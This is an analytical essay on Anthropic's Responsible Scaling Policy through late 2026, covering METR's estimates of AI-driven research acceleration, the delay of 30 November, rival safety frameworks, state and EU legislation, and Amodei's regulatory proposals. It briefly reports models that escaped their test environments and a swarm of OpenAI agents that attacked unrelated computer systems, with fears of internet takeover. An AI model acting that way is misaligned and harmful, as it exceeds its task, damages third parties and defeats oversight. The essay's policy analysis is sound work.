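In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

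A gap of 0.03 is far too small to settle the question. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in a wider assessment that ran until late October, estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Cotra concluded from the same assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate or Cotra's conclusion.

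On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, which it did not identify. A day earlier it had published a safety assessment of its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, which tentatively concluded that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers expected acceleration. That is sensible, since a company that waits for test results will learn about an acceleration only after it has begun.

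Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. It must carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and test its models systematically for bad behaviour. It must also become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to report them through its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this last task on 6 October, almost three months early.

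Anthropic must report publicly on all this and submit the reports to at least one independent reviewer. The detailed rule requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has passed the threshold. Anthropic based its decision on future models, so that review may not be required until a Risk Report covers one of them.

### The delay announced on 30 November

Less than three weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to help improve future ones.

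News reports differed on what else had stopped. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. That would be broader than a delay to one training run, but would still allow internal use and limited access. The 14-day wait bears most directly on the risk from automated research, because that risk begins when a company uses a model to work on its successors.

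Amodei said the delay would give Anthropic time to improve security and alignment (how reliably its models act as people intend). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said no specific incident or concern had prompted it. The RSP did not require the delay, although since version 3.1 it has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit.

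Delaying training addresses the 2023 critics' objections better than holding back a finished model would. It also shows the weakness of leaving the decision to the company, because Anthropic itself will judge whether it has made enough progress. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

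## What other companies and governments adopted

Amodei hoped that other companies would improve on Anthropic's policy and that governments would turn the best parts into law. Most leading developers published similar policies, and since 2025 several governments have begun to mandate them. But these laws mostly require a company to publish and follow a policy it designs itself, and few give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model.

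### The companies that followed

In its February 2026 self-assessment, Anthropic credited the RSP with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, three months after the RSP. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out on 17 May 2024, eight months after the RSP, which is longer than "a few months" suggests.

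OpenAI's first version was stricter than Anthropic's policy in one way. The company rated each model's risk from low to critical in areas such as cybersecurity and CBRN weapons. It would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would stop developing one whose risk stayed critical. That was closer to the stopping condition that Habryka had found missing from the RSP. Google DeepMind called its first version exploratory and aimed to implement it by early 2025.

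Four days after Google DeepMind published its safety framework, companies signed a joint set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 16 companies signed, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. More joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

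In the voluntary commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit, most of the industry adopted the RSP's if-then structure, but no one could enforce the commitments. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called them almost the best one could hope for, but criticized how little attention people paid to what the existing policies contained or whether companies followed them. It also noted that the signatories had promised nothing specific about models they used only internally, where much of the risk might lie.

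By March 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published policies. Its list did not include Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi or the Chinese company Zhipu, the three signatories that the forum post had particularly welcomed.

Companies also began to make their safeguards depend on one another's behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its protections stronger than its rival's. In February 2025 Google DeepMind had warned that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic had included a provision like OpenAI's in version 2.0 of the RSP, in October 2024.

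Each clause is reasonable on its own, because one company's safeguards prevent less harm once a rival has released an equally dangerous model without them, but together the clauses let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone. Amodei had described competition in which companies copied one another's improvements, but by 2025 the three leading developers also had similar exceptions.

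### Turning policies into law

The British government had published guidance on responsible capability scaling before Amodei spoke, and in some respects it suggested more than the RSP required. It wanted thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them. Developers would tell the authorities when a model crossed a threshold, and again before releasing it. They would also warn customers about a possible loss of access, so that a pause would do less damage. But the government said it was not mandating any of this.

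California came closest to an early, legally binding version of a Responsible Scaling Policy with SB 1047, a 2024 bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut their models down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

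Anthropic offered in July 2024 to support the bill if legislators amended it. The company objected to state enforcement before any harm had occurred, and preferred to hold developers liable if poor precautions led to a catastrophe. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now likely outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing that it singled out the largest models without considering how people used them.

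Amodei later attributed his "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 to the danger of writing rigid rules too early, a fair concern that he had raised at Bletchley. Still, he offered only cautious support when legislators first came close to giving something like an RSP the force of law.

The European Union went further with its AI Act, which sets binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signatories write a safety framework, send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. It can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model, but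 only in the European market.

Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. Since January 2026, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have had to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Each company still decides what its framework contains and can change it, but must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

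SB 53 makes a published promise enforceable, but not necessarily the promises in Anthropic's RSP. Anthropic still describes the RSP as voluntary and meets its legal obligations through other documents, including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

New York and Illinois have since built on California's approach. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before the law took effect, the governor and legislators replaced much of it with text modelled on SB 53. They kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's, but did not add similar whistleblower protections. Illinois added annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first such requirement in any state in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

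| Measure | Safety framework | Incident reports | Outside audit | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK guidance, 2023 | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | None |
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Required | Within 72 hours | Every year | Court order after harm or an imminent threat |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, 2025 | Required, but not always published in full | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Outside evaluation in many cases | Commission can restrict or withdraw it from the EU market |
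| California SB 53, in force 2026 | Published | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Published | Within 72 hours | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Published | Required | Every year from 2028 | None |

Each state enforces its own law. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and the attorney general can seek $1 million for a first violation. These penalties are small for companies of this size. A company may be deterred more by now having to explain, in public or in court, why it broke its own policy.

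### Washington's informal controls

Congress has passed no comparable law, but the federal government has gained considerable influence over releases. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that calls for a voluntary framework, which would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and states that it creates no licensing requirement.

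Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

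This was a real power to stop a model, but very different from the if-then rules Amodei had described at Bletchley, whose terms developers know in advance. The Commerce Department relied on trade law instead, and the administration kept the framework for reviewing models secret. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of AI policy advocates, asked Trump to publish the framework. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

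On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The first layer includes making sure that models do not hack into other systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

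The accord creates no legal duties and sets no capability thresholds. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

Britain, which asked companies for their policies in 2023, is also still seeking international agreement and has no law of its own on frontier models. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before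 a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### How much of this the RSP caused

Anthropic was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, but it was not the only source of the idea. ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies* discloses that the organization, now called METR, was already advising several parties on such policies in September 2023.

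The British government gave the other companies a separate reason to write policies when it asked for them in September 2023. The following month, its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* noted that several developers were already putting responsible scaling into action. On 26 October, five weeks after the RSP and the day before the government published the companies' answers, OpenAI announced that it was writing a "risk-informed development policy". OpenAI could have been responding to Anthropic, to the government, or to the researchers who had advised Anthropic.

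There is better evidence that voluntary policies in general influenced the law. California's legislators observed in the opening findings of SB 53 that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent enough. It is easier to require what companies already do, as Christiano had expected when he argued that RSPs would make regulation more likely. Anthropic claims only that the principles behind these policies, including its own, "helped to inform" the laws, which seems right.

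The RSP probably sped up this process by giving other companies and officials a complete example to work from, but it was probably not necessary, given how many people were working on the same idea. Anthropic had hoped that the RSP's thresholds would prompt governments to act, but they did not. Amodei attributed policymakers' new openness in 2026 to clear evidence of AI's risks, early signs of its economic benefits and disruption, and a public backlash against unregulated AI. His leading example of the risks was Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities showed that AI could disrupt the financial sector and critical infrastructure.

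### Amodei's changing proposals

Amodei asked for less regulation in 2025 than he had in 2023. Before Bletchley, he told the Senate that Congress should consider mandatory tests for every new model. By February 2025, Anthropic was asking governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure the risks. That June, Amodei argued in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation and called for a federal transparency standard.

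Amodei later explained that the dangers had still been too unclear for detailed rules, which would have made companies spend their effort on requirements that mattered little and failed to cover the largest risks. He wanted to make companies disclose their tests and incidents first, then use that evidence to write narrower and stricter laws. He also admitted that transparency had felt like all that was politically possible.

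In June 2026 Amodei concluded that it was time for stricter laws. He compared AI models to aircraft and proposed that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. A government agency could do the testing or license private organisations to do it. The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. To prevent abuse, Amodei wanted the law to limit this power to the four dangers and include protections against political favouritism.

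By September he wanted to slow the whole industry down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these problems from them. He now proposed evaluators inside every leading company, shared limits on AI progress among democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

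Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the heads of several rival companies endorsed the plan within hours. Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, and Washington dismissed it as a hoax.

On 30 November, the day of Burnham's announcement, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Parekh summarises what they would require of companies at or near the frontier:

- Assess a model's risks when its training or internal use begins, as well as before release.
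- Submit to tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block both release and internal training.
- Give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- Stop training or deployment at set capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The last principle is an if-then commitment, and it is stronger than any Anthropic has made on its own since February, when it dropped its general promise to pause. A law binding every leading American developer would ease the company's worry about stopping while others continued, though foreign competitors could still continue.

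A law would not remove the difficulty of telling when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic struggled with this even though it had full access to its models and could rewrite its tests. A regulator would face the same uncertainty, and companies would be ready to challenge its decisions in court. The law would therefore have to specify who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear, the question critics raised about the RSP in 2023.

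Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He argues that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He would keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed the new rules. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both positions, though he would accept federal limits on state laws about more ordinary matters such as deepfakes.

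### Who should write the rules

Anthropic would have to follow these laws but could also profit from them. When Amodei made his June proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. A requirement to do what Anthropic already does costs the company little but may cost its competitors a great deal.

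Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks letting him shape the regulation of his own industry is a mistake. Karpf argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefited Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf points out that the law requires banks to admit supervisors. Evaluators who depend on a company for access, and could earn far more by joining it, have reasons not to offend it. Karpf thinks they would end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron.

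METR's work at Anthropic supports part of this argument. METR has been willing to criticise the company, but Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see. A law could take that decision away from the company.

Amodei's November proposal would make embedded evaluators compulsory, which answers Karpf's point about enforcement. It leaves open who should choose and pay the evaluators, and how much weight legislators should give to Anthropic's advice. Legislators can at least check whether a proposal would require more of Anthropic than the company already requires of itself. The proposed waiting period would, since it is at least four times as long as Anthropic's self-imposed 14 days.
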